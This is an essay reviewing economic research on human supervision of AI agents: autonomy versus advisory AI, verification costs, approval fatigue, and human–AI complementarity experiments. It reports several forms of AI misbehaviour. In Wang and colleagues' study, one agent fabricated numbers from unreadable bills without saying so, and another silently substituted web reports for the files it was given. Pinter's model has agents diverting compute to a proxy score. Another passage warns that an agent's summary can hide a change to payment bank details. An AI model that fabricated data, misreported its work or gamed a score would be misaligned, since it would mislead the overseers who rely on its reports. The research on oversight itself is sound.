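To see whether AI use follows this pattern, Demirer and colleagues combined ratings of which tasks AI could speed up with Anthropic's 2025 data on the tasks people gave its Claude models. They had a language model supply the order in which people do their tasks in 872 American occupations, and used sequences written by practitioners for 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement and order management.

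AI-executed steps did sit next to each other more often than in random reshufflings of the same data. The average run of AI steps was 1.45 steps long in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes. A step was also more likely to go to AI if the step just before or after it did, by about 11 percentage points for each neighbour. That difference fell to between four and six points in comparisons of similar occupations or similar kinds of work, and steps two places away then made no clear difference.

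Demirer and colleagues last tested whether AI is used less when the steps suited to it are scattered. In the business processes, AI did a smaller share of the steps when the suitable ones were more spread out, even when the share of suitable steps was the same. They found no clear effect in the occupations and suggest this is because a language model had to infer the order of tasks there. That is plausible, but the business-process data have a weakness too. Each step was labelled by matching it to the nearest occupational task, and only 4% of the steps were labelled as done by AI.

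The paper stresses that all these results are associations. People may give AI two neighbouring steps simply because both are easy for it. The data also don't record human checks or how long they took, so they support the idea that steps done by AI cluster together but don't show that checks take much time. The average run was 1.45 steps, so most runs were a single step and there were few chains for an extra check to interrupt. Agents now work through much longer sequences, so the same test on late-2026 data would be more informative.

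### AI that works and AI that only advises

For a whole economy, the cost of restricting AI depends on what happens to the computing power that people have no time to work with. Ide and Talamàs (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*, study this with a model called a knowledge hierarchy. Each person has a level of knowledge *z* between 0 and 1 and can solve that fraction of the problems they meet. Less knowledgeable people become workers, who take on problems and pass up the ones they can't solve. More knowledgeable people become solvers, who deal only with these exceptions. If answering a request takes a solver a fraction *h* of the time a worker spends on a problem, one solver can support

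1 / (*h*(1 − *z*))

workers. With *h* = 0.5 and workers who can solve 80% of problems, that is ten workers. If the solver can solve 95%, the eleven people together solve 9.5 problems in the time they would need to solve 8.95 separately.

Ide and Talamàs add AI agents, which all have the same knowledge and run on a fixed supply of computing power. Autonomous agents can work on problems themselves, alone or with a person to turn to for help, and can also advise people. Non-autonomous agents can only advise. They assume there are more agents than people have time to work with. Surplus agents can still produce output alone if they are autonomous but go unused if they can only advise, so output is strictly higher with autonomy.

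The gap also grows with the supply of chips. If AI only advises, a person still has to take on every problem, so output can't rise above the throughput ceiling of one solved problem per person at a time. With autonomous agents, each extra unit of computing power adds output, even if AI never gets smarter.

Autonomous AI mainly benefits the most knowledgeable people, who can leave routine work to agents and focus on problems the agents can't solve. The least knowledgeable gain most from AI that only advises, because it helps them with hard problems without competing for their work, and surplus computing power makes the advice free. In one of the paper's illustrations, *h* is 0.5, people's knowledge is evenly spread, and AI can solve 85% of problems. If a solved problem is worth 1, the formulas give the least knowledgeable person a wage of about 0.36 without AI, 0.43 with autonomous AI and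 0.85 with AI that only advises. The most knowledgeable person earns about 1.58 without AI and 2 with autonomous AI. A rule against autonomy would therefore make some people much better off, even though it would reduce total output.

None of this shows how much output organisations lose by supervising AI in practice, because the loss that Ide and Talamàs find comes from forbidding AI to take on work. An AI that can only advise is far more restricted than a supervised agent, which does most of the work itself. The model includes firms in which agents do the work and a person handles the exceptions, but only when AI is autonomous. Allianz's pet-insurance system, which settles about half of claims alone and refers uncertain ones to people, would count as autonomous.

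Their formula suggests that one common form of control, requiring every agent to have a person to turn to, needs fewer people per agent as AI improves. With *h* = 0.5, one person could support 13 agents that solve 85% of problems, or 200 agents that solve 99%. Better AI would not reduce the time needed to approve every action, because each approval would still take a few minutes. The result for support depends on failures being obvious, as they always are in the model, but a real agent can be confidently wrong. An unsolved problem in the model also produces nothing rather than causing harm, so supervision has no damage to prevent. Ide and Talamàs call their two cases extremes and expect most real applications to fall in between.

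### Removing people altogether

The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, argue that most of the value comes from needing no people at all (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025, *The future of AI is already written*). They compare giving a cleaner better equipment, such as a vacuum cleaner or a robotic arm, with building a robot that cleans a room alone. However good the equipment is, each room needs a person in it, whereas a manufacturer could build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms at once. The founders think the same logic applies to almost every job, so machines that replace workers will eventually outcompete tools that assist them.

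In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, Erdil and Barnett argue against AI leaders who expect the main benefits to come from faster research. The American economy spends about 20 times as much on all labour as on labour for research and development, and they estimate that 1% more labour raises output by about 0.6%. If that figure held for very large changes, which is uncertain, ten times as much labour would raise output about fourfold, and a hundred times as much about sixteenfold, before anyone reinvested the proceeds. A limit on how much AI work each person can supervise would then slow the whole economy's growth as well as raise individual firms' costs.

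The cleaning example has the same gap as the comparison between autonomous and advisory AI. It compares a person using a tool with a robot working alone, and leaves out a person supervising many robots. If each of a thousand robots needed human help 1% of the time, ten people could supervise them all. Removing those ten would save their wages, but most of the gain would already have come from replacing the other 990 cleaners. The founders' argument is strongest against control that needs a person for every unit of work, and it weakens as each supervisor covers more machines.

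They expect AI to eventually replace even those supervisors. In *How to fully automate software engineering*, Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) predict that engineers will move from writing code to oversight, decisions and planning until AI can do these too. They think software engineering may be among the first white-collar jobs that AI starts to automate and among the last that it finishes automating. One reason is that developers train agents by grading their work automatically. A program can easily grade code that has good tests, but it's much harder to grade whether code will be easy to maintain, or whether an agent has understood a customer who doesn't quite know what they want. The three founded Mechanize, which is building better training environments for such tasks, so they have a commercial interest in the future they predict.

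Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) consider benefits well beyond those to individual firms. In *Life after work*, they expect full automation to make wages collapse, perhaps below what a person needs to live on, while most people become much better off through other income, cheaper goods and medical progress. They therefore think delaying full automation would mean giving up very large benefits, even if it saved jobs.

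They also consider full automation inevitable. In *Technocalvinism*, Drago rejects this and argues that societies can choose which technologies to develop first. The founders' own evidence is compatible with his view. They explain that countries could restrict nuclear power because coal, gas and other fuels did nearly the same job, while nuclear weapons spread because they had no close substitute. Whether supervised automation can last would then depend on how well it substitutes for full automation. If it keeps most of the gain, it resembles coal and gas, and organisations could stick with it while giving up little. The claim of inevitability therefore assumes that human control gives up a great deal, so it can't be used as evidence that it does.

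### When something else runs out first

Human attention limits output only when it is the scarcest input. If a firm can afford computing power for 500 AI tasks a day and its reviewers can check 800, dismissing the reviewers would save their wages but wouldn't get any more tasks done. If the firm could afford 5,000 tasks, the same reviewers would hold it to 800, or 16% of its capacity.

Garicano (2025), in *The Economics of Superabundant AI*, uses the knowledge hierarchy to show why people stay valuable while computing power is scarce. If there are more worthwhile problems than AI has the capacity to attempt, computing power has a price, and a person who solves a problem frees some of it for other problems. Garicano compares this to paying people for fuel efficiency. If there is more computing power than the problems require and AI is autonomous, that price falls to zero and everyone less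 knowledgeable than the AI loses their job. If AI isn't autonomous, every problem still needs a person, so all the income goes to labour and wages move closer together. Garicano's example is radiology. AI had beaten radiologists on some benchmarks by 2017, but real-world variation and legal liability have kept people in the work, and their wages are at record highs.

Garicano's argument that computing power is scarce relative to problems is a weaker defence of human control than it looks. Ide and Talamàs also assume this scarcity, yet they find that autonomy raises output, because computing power in their model is still plentiful relative to human time. The scarcity protects people's wages, but it doesn't stop their supervision from reducing output. Human approval would leave output unchanged only if computing power were so scarce that people could easily keep up with all the work it did.

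When computing is expensive, early checks are also useful because they prevent wasted AI work. In the market-report example at 95% success, AI runs about 3.5 steps per finished report with a single final check and 3.2 with three checks. To justify the extra 20 minutes of checking, running each step would have to cost as much as 58 minutes of the reviewer's time. At 70% success, a cost equal to about three minutes would be enough. Expensive computing therefore strengthens the case for frequent checks mostly while AI is still unreliable.

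Physical work and other tasks that AI can't yet do may also hold back output. In the Epoch AI essay, Erdil and Barnett judged that only six of a medical scientist's 14 listed tasks call for abstract reasoning alone. The others include preparing tissue samples and using laboratory equipment. If all 14 took equally long and AI did those six instantly, the job would go 1.75 times as fast without supervision. If approvals took a tenth of the time the six tasks used to take, it would go 1.63 times as fast, a loss of only 7%. If machines could do 11 of the tasks, with approvals taking the same proportion of time, the job would go 4.7 times as fast without supervision and 3.4 times as fast with it, a loss of 27%. The loss from supervision can therefore be small while other bottlenecks remain, and it grows as they disappear. *GATE* (2025), Epoch AI's simulation of how AI could affect economic growth,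 includes several bottlenecks that may last longer, such as the time and expense of building new capacity, limits on energy, and resources like land that investment can't increase.

Demand can also be a limit, as it is for an insurer with a fixed number of claims. Garicano argues that the supply of work isn't fixed across the economy, because firms can turn vague needs into tasks that AI can attempt. They will do so as long as preparing a task costs less than the value AI is likely to create. If a solved problem is worth $1,000 and AI solves 85% of them, preparation has to cost less than $850. If it costs $300, firms keep creating tasks until computing power is scarce again, but they stop if it costs $900. Garicano counts verification among these preparation costs, along with specifying the job, supplying the data and making the result safe to pay for. A cheaper way to check AI's work would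 therefore make more work worth giving to AI, but dropping the check might leave customers unwilling to pay for the result.

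## The case that supervision turns into a formality

An organisation can also keep formal control after it has lost real control, with a person's name on every decision and nobody able to notice a bad one. People who expect this to happen argue that organisations often give up real control without meaning to, not that human control sacrifices too much productivity. They add that control can seem to reduce productivity very little because it has become a formality.

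Measuring the share of the gain kept can't reveal that supervision has become a formality. In the claims office, a six-minute review cost 10 and left 89% of the gain. If handlers start approving claims in 20 seconds, the review costs about 0.56 and the share rises to 99%. The firm then appears to keep nearly all the benefit without giving up control, but the handlers no longer exercise any real control.

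### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, give an economic account of why firms might drift this way. They compare two costs for every task. The cost to automate is

*i* / *K*,

where *i* ranks tasks from the easiest (0) to the hardest (1) and *K* is the computing power and knowledge that AI can draw on. The cost to verify is

*w* · *t* / *S*,

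where *w* is the reviewer's wage, *t* is how long it takes for the truth about a result to come out, and *S* is the reviewer's experience. A programmer learns within milliseconds whether code compiles, while an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was a good bet. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can foresee some of what time would reveal.

A firm automates a task when AI costs less than the wage. It can afford to check the result when checking costs less than its verification budget, the most it will spend on checking. These two conditions divide work into four zones. The percentages in the table are invented to show how the zones fit together.

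| | People can afford to check the result | People can't afford to check it |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is cheaper than a person** | Safe industrial zone (30% of tasks) | Runaway risk zone (30%) |
| **AI is dearer than a person** | Human artisan zone (20%) | Pure tacit zone (20%) |

Catalini and colleagues define the measurability gap as the share of tasks AI can do affordably minus the share people can affordably check. Here that is 60% minus 50%, or ten percentage points. They acknowledge that the gap understates the danger, because 30% of tasks are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. With unlimited computing power, AI could do every task cheaply, but people could afford to check only half of them. Better AI therefore increases both the work people can responsibly hand over and the work AI can do that they can't afford to check.

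The verification formula counts waiting as part of the burden of verification, on the grounds that somebody remains responsible until the outcome is known. That makes sense for an insurer pricing a risk, but waiting takes up none of a reviewer's working time. A reviewer can spend an hour on a ten-year forecast and then move on to other work, so the model is less informative about the throughput ceiling than it first appears.

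### Why they expect checking to weaken

In a "human in the loop" arrangement, people check or approve what AI does. Catalini and colleagues call this arrangement unstable because, in their model, successful automation erodes people's ability to check it.

People gain experience by doing routine work, which AI takes over. In the model, people's long-run experience equals the time they spend on routine work, plus any simulated practice, divided by the rate at which experience fades. If routine work falls from 50% of their time to 10% and no practice replaces it, experience falls to a fifth of its old level. At the same wage, each check then costs five times as much, so the cost of checking exceeds the budget for more tasks. The remaining experts are scarce and may charge more. An expert who works twice as fast for three times the pay costs 50% more per check. The experts' corrections also become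 training data, so careful reviewing helps to automate their jobs.

A firm might reasonably respond by having one AI check another, but similar systems can share blind spots. Suppose an AI gets 5% of cases wrong, and a second AI catches 90% of the errors that fall outside any shared blind spot. If the two share none, 0.5% of cases are wrong and go uncaught. If half of the errors fall in a shared blind spot, that figure rises to 2.75%, while the firm's records still show every case as checked.

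Catalini and colleagues don't calibrate their model to data. They take wages, verification budgets and the growth of computing power as given, and their graphs are illustrations. Some of their conclusions also follow closely from definitions. Once a machine can do a check, such as running a test on code, they reclassify it as execution, so verification always means the checks that still need a person. In the model, agents' work that nobody can affordably verify adds nothing to output, even if it is right. Output therefore can't outgrow people's capacity to check, whereas a real firm still benefits from following good advice it can't check. The model is a clear account of how control could erode, but it isn't evidence of how fast this happens or whether it is happening at all.

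The paper is also less fatalistic than MIT Sloan's press release about it, *In tomorrow's AI economy, what's the role of humans?* (2026), which describes the time a person needs to check AI's work as fixed by biology. According to the paper, better monitoring tools can reveal problems sooner, and simulated practice can replace some of the lost experience. Some results are also easy to check without knowing how the AI produced them, as when a mathematician verifies a proof.

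### Checking as a product

Catalini and colleagues also argue that verification is itself productive, because when anyone can produce plausible output for almost nothing, customers will pay for output that somebody stands behind. They advise firms to organise work as a "sandwich", in which people set the aims, machines do the work, and people check it and take responsibility. They point to ElevenLabs, an AI voice company that launched an insured voice agent in February 2026. To get the insurance, the agent had to undergo simulated attacks that helped insurers assess its risks.

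If they are right, the formula for the share of the gain kept omits the extra money a firm can charge for a guaranteed result. Suppose a review costs 10 but lets the firm charge 15 more. With the claims office's other figures, the firm then gains more from supervised automation (100) than from full automation (95). The extra 15 depends on customers being able to tell whether a reviewer checked the work or only signed it off, which is presumably why Catalini and colleagues emphasise insurance and audit trails so heavily.

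But more checking doesn't always help the whole economy. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models firms whose AI agents can divert computing power from useful work to raising a score that their owners don't care about. The owner keeps what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority but can't reverse what an agent has already done. If every firm spends more on verification, useful AI work increases and so does the demand for labour. Wages then rise, which makes useful AI work less profitable and restores some of the agents' incentive to divert. Pinter finds that moving money from AI capacity into verification can still make people better off, but adding verification without reducing capacity may not.

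### A worker with good reasons not to check

Whatever the firm wants, an individual worker has to do the checking. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who is neither lazy nor biased and knows exactly how good the AI is. The worker can do a task by hand, or delegate it to AI and choose how hard to check the result. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task by hand.

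The institution has more at stake than the worker, who bears the effort. With the paper's default settings, the payoffs are

worker: 14*p* − 6 − *c*

institution: 26*p* − 12 − 0.3*c*,

where *p* is the chance that the task succeeds and *c* is the worker's cost. A person working alone succeeds 75% of the time, and the AI succeeds 65% of the time at no cost. Let the cost of doing the task by hand be 2.5. Checking with effort *s*, between 0 and 1, costs the worker *s* and catches a fraction

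1 − 1/(1 + 2α*s*)

of the AI's errors, where α now stands for skill at checking. At full effort, a weak checker with α = 0.1 catches 17% of errors and a strong one with α = 1 catches 67%.

Catching an error is worth 14 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8 to the worker, which is the value of redoing the task minus the effort of redoing it. Since the AI errs 35% of the time, checking is worth 2.8 times the fraction of errors caught, minus the checking effort *s*. The weak checker's first bit of effort returns 0.56 per unit, and further effort returns even less, so the weak checker does best not to check at all. The strong checker's first bit of effort returns 5.6 per unit, and adding more remains worthwhile up to a total of about 0.68.

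| Worker's best choice | Chance of success | Worker's payoff | Institution's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI: do the task by hand | 75% | 2.0 | 6.75 |
| Weak checker (α = 0.1): delegate, no checking | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Moderate checker (α = 0.25): delegate, some checking | 69% | 3.2 | 5.8 |
| Strong checker (α = 1): delegate, careful checking | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |

Every worker is better off with AI, but the institution gains only from workers whose α is above about 0.37. The moderate checker looks for errors, but the institution still does worse than it did before AI.

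The change can also come suddenly. In the model, a worker's payoff rises or falls in a straight line with the share of tasks delegated, so the best choice is to delegate all of them or none. The weak checker works by hand as long as that costs less than 1.4. At 1.4, both choices give the worker 3.1. Just above it, the worker delegates everything without checking, and the institution's payoff drops from 7.08 to 4.9, although the worker's payoff hardly changes. Huang and colleagues show that the switch becomes gradual if delegating gets harder the more a worker does it, but the institution can still lose.

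A more accurate AI can trigger the same switch. When the AI is right 65% of the time, a weak checker who can do the task by hand with 1 unit of effort does so, and the institution gets 7.2. If the AI improves to 70%, the same worker delegates without checking and the institution gets 6.2. The loss disappears once the AI is right about 74% of the time, nearly as often as the person. This kind of harm therefore occurs while AI is accurate enough that workers delegate to it but still less accurate than they are, and some tasks are already past that stage.

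The payoffs are also per task, and a worker who delegates has time for more tasks. If an office could complete two unchecked tasks for every one it used to do by hand, its total payoff would rise from 6.75 to 9.8. It would have gained productivity but lost control of quality, and the loss would not show in its overall figures.

Huang and colleagues show how to fit the model to real data, using one clinician who read 38 chest X-ray cases. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 17 cases when working alone and in 15 with AI, but took about a third less time per case with AI. The AI by itself was right in 14 cases. This is the pattern the theory describes, but a difference of two cases is too small to prove anything, and Huang and colleagues present the exercise as an illustration. The fitted model even predicts that this clinician would choose to work without AI.

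### Reviewers who can't keep up

Workers in that model understand what they are choosing, but Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that people overseeing agents often can't understand what they are approving. An agent produces plans, reasoning, tool calls and results faster than anyone can read them, and repeatedly stops to ask for permission. The person overseeing it usually also wants the job done. Many stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. They also argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", because long use of automation weakens the attention and skill that oversight needs.

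Summaries don't necessarily solve this. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) warns that a short report on a long series of steps can hide the decisive one. A manager who reads that an agent "updated the supplier records" may not realise that it also changed the bank details used for payments.

Weak approval can also affect how the AI behaves, because developers often train and evaluate systems on signals from users. If a tired reviewer accepts any fluent explanation and the developer counts each approval as a success, training will favour confident summaries that are easy to skim, even if nobody intends this. Reviewers then find even less to question. This mechanism is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues' position paper doesn't measure how often it occurs. Much of the research on oversight is also older than today's agents, as *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out. Accepting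 or rejecting one suggested function is a different job from judging a patch that an agent produced through a long series of edits and commands.

This worry predates AI agents. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms used by governments and found that people often cannot do what the policies ask, and that the policies then lend legitimacy to algorithms that officials might otherwise have rejected. On this view, a nominal human check can be worse than none, because it gives a false sense of security and lets agencies and vendors avoid blame. Green has since added that overseers have many cases to review and a tight schedule, as Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports.

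### Changing the checker's choice

Defenders of supervised automation can accept most of this and reply that managers design the reviewer's job. If reviewers check too little because checking isn't worth the effort to them, managers can make it worth the effort. Huang and colleagues consider several ways to do this, and their formulas show how much different remedies would achieve with the weak checker in the example.

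| What the institution does about the weak checker | Its payoff |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.9 |
| Pays a reward of 0.2 per unit of checking effort | 4.9 |
| Provides a tool that halves the effort of checking | 5.2 |
| Compels checking at full effort | 5.7 |
| Has the worker do the task by hand | 6.75 |
| Raises the worker's skill to α = 1, or assigns a strong checker | 8.5 |

The reward fails because it lowers the skill level at which checking becomes worthwhile only from about 0.18 to 0.14, and this worker's skill is 0.1. Even if the worker made a full effort, the institution would be worse off than before AI, because the worker can't recognise most of the errors. Money and pressure help with people who could check well but don't bother. When people lack the skill to check well, the choice of reviewer matters far more. The table doesn't include the cost of training.

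Tools might make people better at checking AI output as well as reduce the effort it takes, but one improvement doesn't guarantee the other. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* describes an experiment in which people engaged more with an AI's output when checking took less effort or mistakes mattered more. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), the last of three user studies tested an interface that showed a task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants found errors faster, but they also felt more confident without a meaningful change in accuracy, which is close to what people mean by a formality.

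Mitchell and colleagues suggest that organisations test whether their reviewers are effective by planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the reviewers catch. They also propose rotating reviewers, having someone re-examine past decisions, separating the reviewer from whoever benefits from approval, and dropping targets that reward volume. Several of these measures work even while a reviewer's judgement is failing. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance. Reviewers may also learn to look for the planted errors and little else.

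*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) recommends that organisations audit human oversight as strictly as any other check, because otherwise an untested result can pass as one that a person has verified. Green would require government agencies to show evidence that their proposed form of oversight works, and then win democratic approval, before they adopt an algorithm. A company doesn't answer to the public in this way, but it could require the same evidence before relying on its reviewers.

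Restoring real control takes back some of the time that the 20-second approvals had saved, though the remedies differ widely in how much time they need. In the claims office, returning to a six-minute review lowers the share of the gain kept from 99% to 89%. Planting one false claim for every 20 real ones adds 5% to the reviewing time and lowers the share by only about half a percentage point. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend having people record their own decision before they see the AI's, which takes much longer. If handlers did that for one claim in ten, and spent the full hour on each, the share would fall to 80%.

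## Whether human review makes the results better

Catching errors can save an organisation more than the review costs, but a reviewer who turns right answers into wrong ones adds wages and makes decisions worse.

Counting only the errors a reviewer catches therefore makes review look better than it is. In the earlier example, the AI gets 2% of cases wrong and the reviewer catches 70% of its errors, which removes 14 errors in 1,000 cases. But the reviewer also looks at 980 right answers, and wrongly overruling more than one in 70 of them would leave more errors than before. If the AI's error rate falls to 0.2%, the limit is about one in 700. As AI becomes more accurate, reviewers have to be much more careful about disagreeing with it. An organisation may still want the review if the errors it removes do more harm than the ones it adds. For example, an insurer might accept paying a few bad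 claims to stop refusing good ones.

### Which partner is stronger

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people, AI and the two together on the same task. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, before most research on generative AI. To put accuracy, error and quality on one scale, the paper expressed each difference in standard deviations. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, people or AI.

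The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination beat both, with an average gain of 0.46 over people alone. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. One group of researchers found both patterns using the same experimental design, in which participants saw the AI's prediction and then decided.

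| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Compared with full automation, having a human make the decision raised accuracy by 17 percentage points in the first task and lowered it by four in the second. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are better at telling when to trust the AI. They didn't test this explanation, but it would account for both results.

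The kind of task also mattered. Combinations of people and AI lost 0.27 when people chose from a fixed set of options, and gained 0.19 when they created something, such as text or images. The gain is based on only 34 results and could be due to chance, though the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so the findings apply directly to the usual form of human approval.

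Generative AI hasn't changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to search for newer experiments and extract their results, and by October 2026 it had 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with generative AI did better than people alone by 0.53. Only 171 of the results included a measurement of the AI alone, and in those, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35. Leaving out unusual experiments reduced this shortfall to 0.20.

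The update includes only peer-reviewed papers, and peer review takes time, so most of these experiments probably tested models much weaker than those of late 2026. Stronger models would outperform humans in more tasks, and in the earlier data, human decisions made results worse in tasks where the AI was better. The comparison is also demanding, because an organisation doesn't always know beforehand whether the human or the AI is better, though it can often find out by trying both on past cases.

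### Radiologists who saw the AI's predictions

A more accurate adviser often fails to help experts, even though they can ignore bad advice. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They had 227 professional radiologists assess real patients' chest X-rays under four conditions: with the image alone, with an AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The AI, an image classifier trained on about 250,000 X-rays, gave the probability of each disease but did not have the history. The researchers treated the combined judgement of five experienced chest specialists, who saw the image and the history, as the right answer.

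The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, scoring 0.85 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A statistical combination of the AI's prediction and a radiologist's own assessment would have scored 0.88, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked. Part of that information was the clinical history, which brought their assessments 4% closer to the specialists'.

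However, showing radiologists the AI's predictions didn't improve their assessments on average, and they took about 4% longer. Most of them would have agreed more closely with the specialists if they had just followed the AI. They did take its predictions into account, since the gap between their assessments and the AI's shrank by 18%. Confident predictions that a disease was absent improved their assessments, but uncertain predictions made them worse, and the two effects cancelled out.

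To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how radiologists updated their beliefs. Their equation, leaving out random error, is

log odds with AI = *b* · (evidence from the AI) + *d* · (log odds without AI),

where the odds are the probability of disease divided by the probability of no disease. Someone who combined the information correctly would have *b* = *d* = 1 and would count as evidence from the AI only what it added to their own knowledge. The best-fitting version had *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, and the radiologists in it treated the AI's prediction as independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image.

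These are two separate mistakes. Suppose the AI's prediction would justify multiplying the odds of disease by nine if it were entirely new evidence. With *b* = 0.26, a radiologist multiplies them by only about 1.8. That is too little if the prediction is based on something the radiologist missed, but too much if it is based only on a shadow the radiologist has already taken into account.

The experiment used an older, specialised system, and its result doesn't hold for all medical imaging. In a large Swedish trial, radiologists reading mammograms with AI caught more cancers than pairs of radiologists without it. But the experiment does show that expertise and useful private information aren't enough to make a person's final decision better than the AI's. The person also has to know how much the AI's advice adds.

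### Counting the same evidence twice

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models what happens to the second mistake as AI improves. In the model, a person estimates an unknown quantity from many small clues of equal value. The person and the AI each have some of the clues, and the person also has a share λ of the AI's clues. The person sees the AI's overall estimate but not the clues behind it.

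Let *P* be the precision of what anyone would know before looking at the case (precision is the inverse of variance, so more is better). Let *H* be the precision of the person's clues and *A* that of the AI's. The expected squared error is 1/(*P* + *H*) for the person alone and 1/(*P* + *A*) for the AI alone. For a person who treats the AI's estimate as independent, it is

1/*T* + 2λ*A*/*T*², where *T* = *P* + *H* + *A*.

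The first term is the error this person would make if the two estimates were independent. The second is the extra error caused by their overlap, including the error from counting shared clues twice.

In the table, two-thirds of the AI's clues are shared. The person always has ten clues, and what anyone would know beforehand is worth another ten. Every ten clues count as one unit of precision, so the person alone has two units and an expected error of 0.50.

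| AI's clues (shared with the person) | AI alone | Person with AI, counting shared clues twice | Person with AI, weighing it correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (2) | 0.77 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 9 (6) | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| 12 (8) | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| 15 (10) | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The person who double-counts does slightly worse with a weak AI than alone. With a moderately good AI, the two together do better than either alone. Once the AI has 12 clues, it does better without this person, even though the person still has two clues it lacks. Someone who weighs the advice correctly never does worse than the AI, and does better as long as they have a clue it lacks. In the last row, the AI has all ten of the person's clues, so the person can't improve on its results even by weighing its advice correctly.

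How much information the person and the AI share therefore matters as much as how good the AI is. If they share fewer than half of the AI's clues, even a weak AI helps the person who double-counts. With the values in the table, if they share more than three-quarters, this person and the AI together never do best, however capable the AI is.

Amin and colleagues conclude that full automation eventually does better if AI keeps improving, people don't learn to use it better, and the AI has access to enough information. If the AI shares only a quarter of its clues with the person, it needs about 26 clues to do better alone. If it can reach only 20, the person should keep the decision despite the double-counting. But an employer can change this limit by connecting its AI to more records, messages or sensors. The model holds the overlap fixed for a given pool of information, and these connections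 enlarge the pool, giving the AI some of what only employees knew.

The person in the model also trusts the AI more than the radiologists did, giving its advice full weight. Underweighting the advice limits the harm from double-counting but also wastes its new information. To correct both mistakes, a person needs to know which part of the advice is new. Amin and colleagues suggest training AI to predict what people miss rather than repeat what they already know.

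### Managers who overrule a test

People at work usually have their own goals as well as their own information. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studies 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers saw the test's recommendation and could overrule it. An earlier version of the paper estimates that the test, introduced gradually at 131 locations, made new employees stay about 15% longer.

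Among managers choosing from similar applicants, those who overruled the test more often made worse hires on average. If they had been acting mainly on better information, such as an impression from an interview, their hires should have been better. Hoffman and colleagues therefore think many of these decisions came from bias or mistakes.

This evidence comes from decisions with real consequences, which most of the experiments lack. But managers weren't randomly assigned to make more or fewer exceptions, so those who made many may have differed in other ways. The researchers judged hires by how long they stayed, which isn't all that an employer wants. The result is also an average, and some exceptions may well have been good. An employer could let managers keep the right to overrule the test, record each exception and compare how those employees turn out with how the others do. Without such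 records, the employer can't tell whether managers' discretion is improving hiring or only making the employer feel more in control.

### Dividing the work

In most of these studies, a person and an AI judged the same case and the person made the final decision. An organisation can instead decide which of them should handle each case. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to assign their X-rays, considering both accuracy and the radiologists' time. They found that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction. Few should go to a radiologist with AI help, though many more would if radiologists correctly combined the AI's prediction with their own judgement. Under this arrangement, people would still make some of the decisions but would no longer approve all of them.

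Experiments on fact-checking had similar results. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) had people and an AI rate whether AI-generated sentences were true. Combining their ratings according to confidence was more accurate than using either alone. Ten further experiments varied how much help the AI gave the raters. Raters relied on the AI too much when they saw its verdict and confidence. The combined ratings were more accurate when raters saw only search results and selected evidence. A reviewer who forms an independent view is more useful as a second opinion, but this takes longer than glancing at the AI's answer.

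The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task. They warn that experiments with divided work may differ from the rest in other ways, so something other than the division may have improved the results.

How to divide work between people and agents depends on what agents are bad at. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025), a study from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, compared 48 freelancers with four agent set-ups on 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design. The set-ups were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands running on either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. The agents' success rates were 32.5–49.5% lower than the freelancers'. On tasks that both completed, the agents took 88.3% less time. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while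 OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude.

At those prices, letting the more expensive agent try first would save money if it succeeded more than about one time in ten, before counting the cost of checking. But the check would have to be good enough to catch the agent's mistakes. One agent couldn't read the amounts on scanned bills, so it made up plausible numbers and delivered a finished spreadsheet without mentioning this. Another had trouble with the company reports it was given and searched for reports on the web instead. A reviewer who judged these results by their appearance would have approved incorrect work.

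Wang and colleagues also tried a mixed team on a data-analysis task that Manus had failed because it couldn't navigate the folders. A person collected the files and the agent did the rest correctly, finishing 68.7% faster than a person working alone. This is a single example, and the person provided access to the files rather than judgement. Better software could provide that access, and the task would then no longer need a person.

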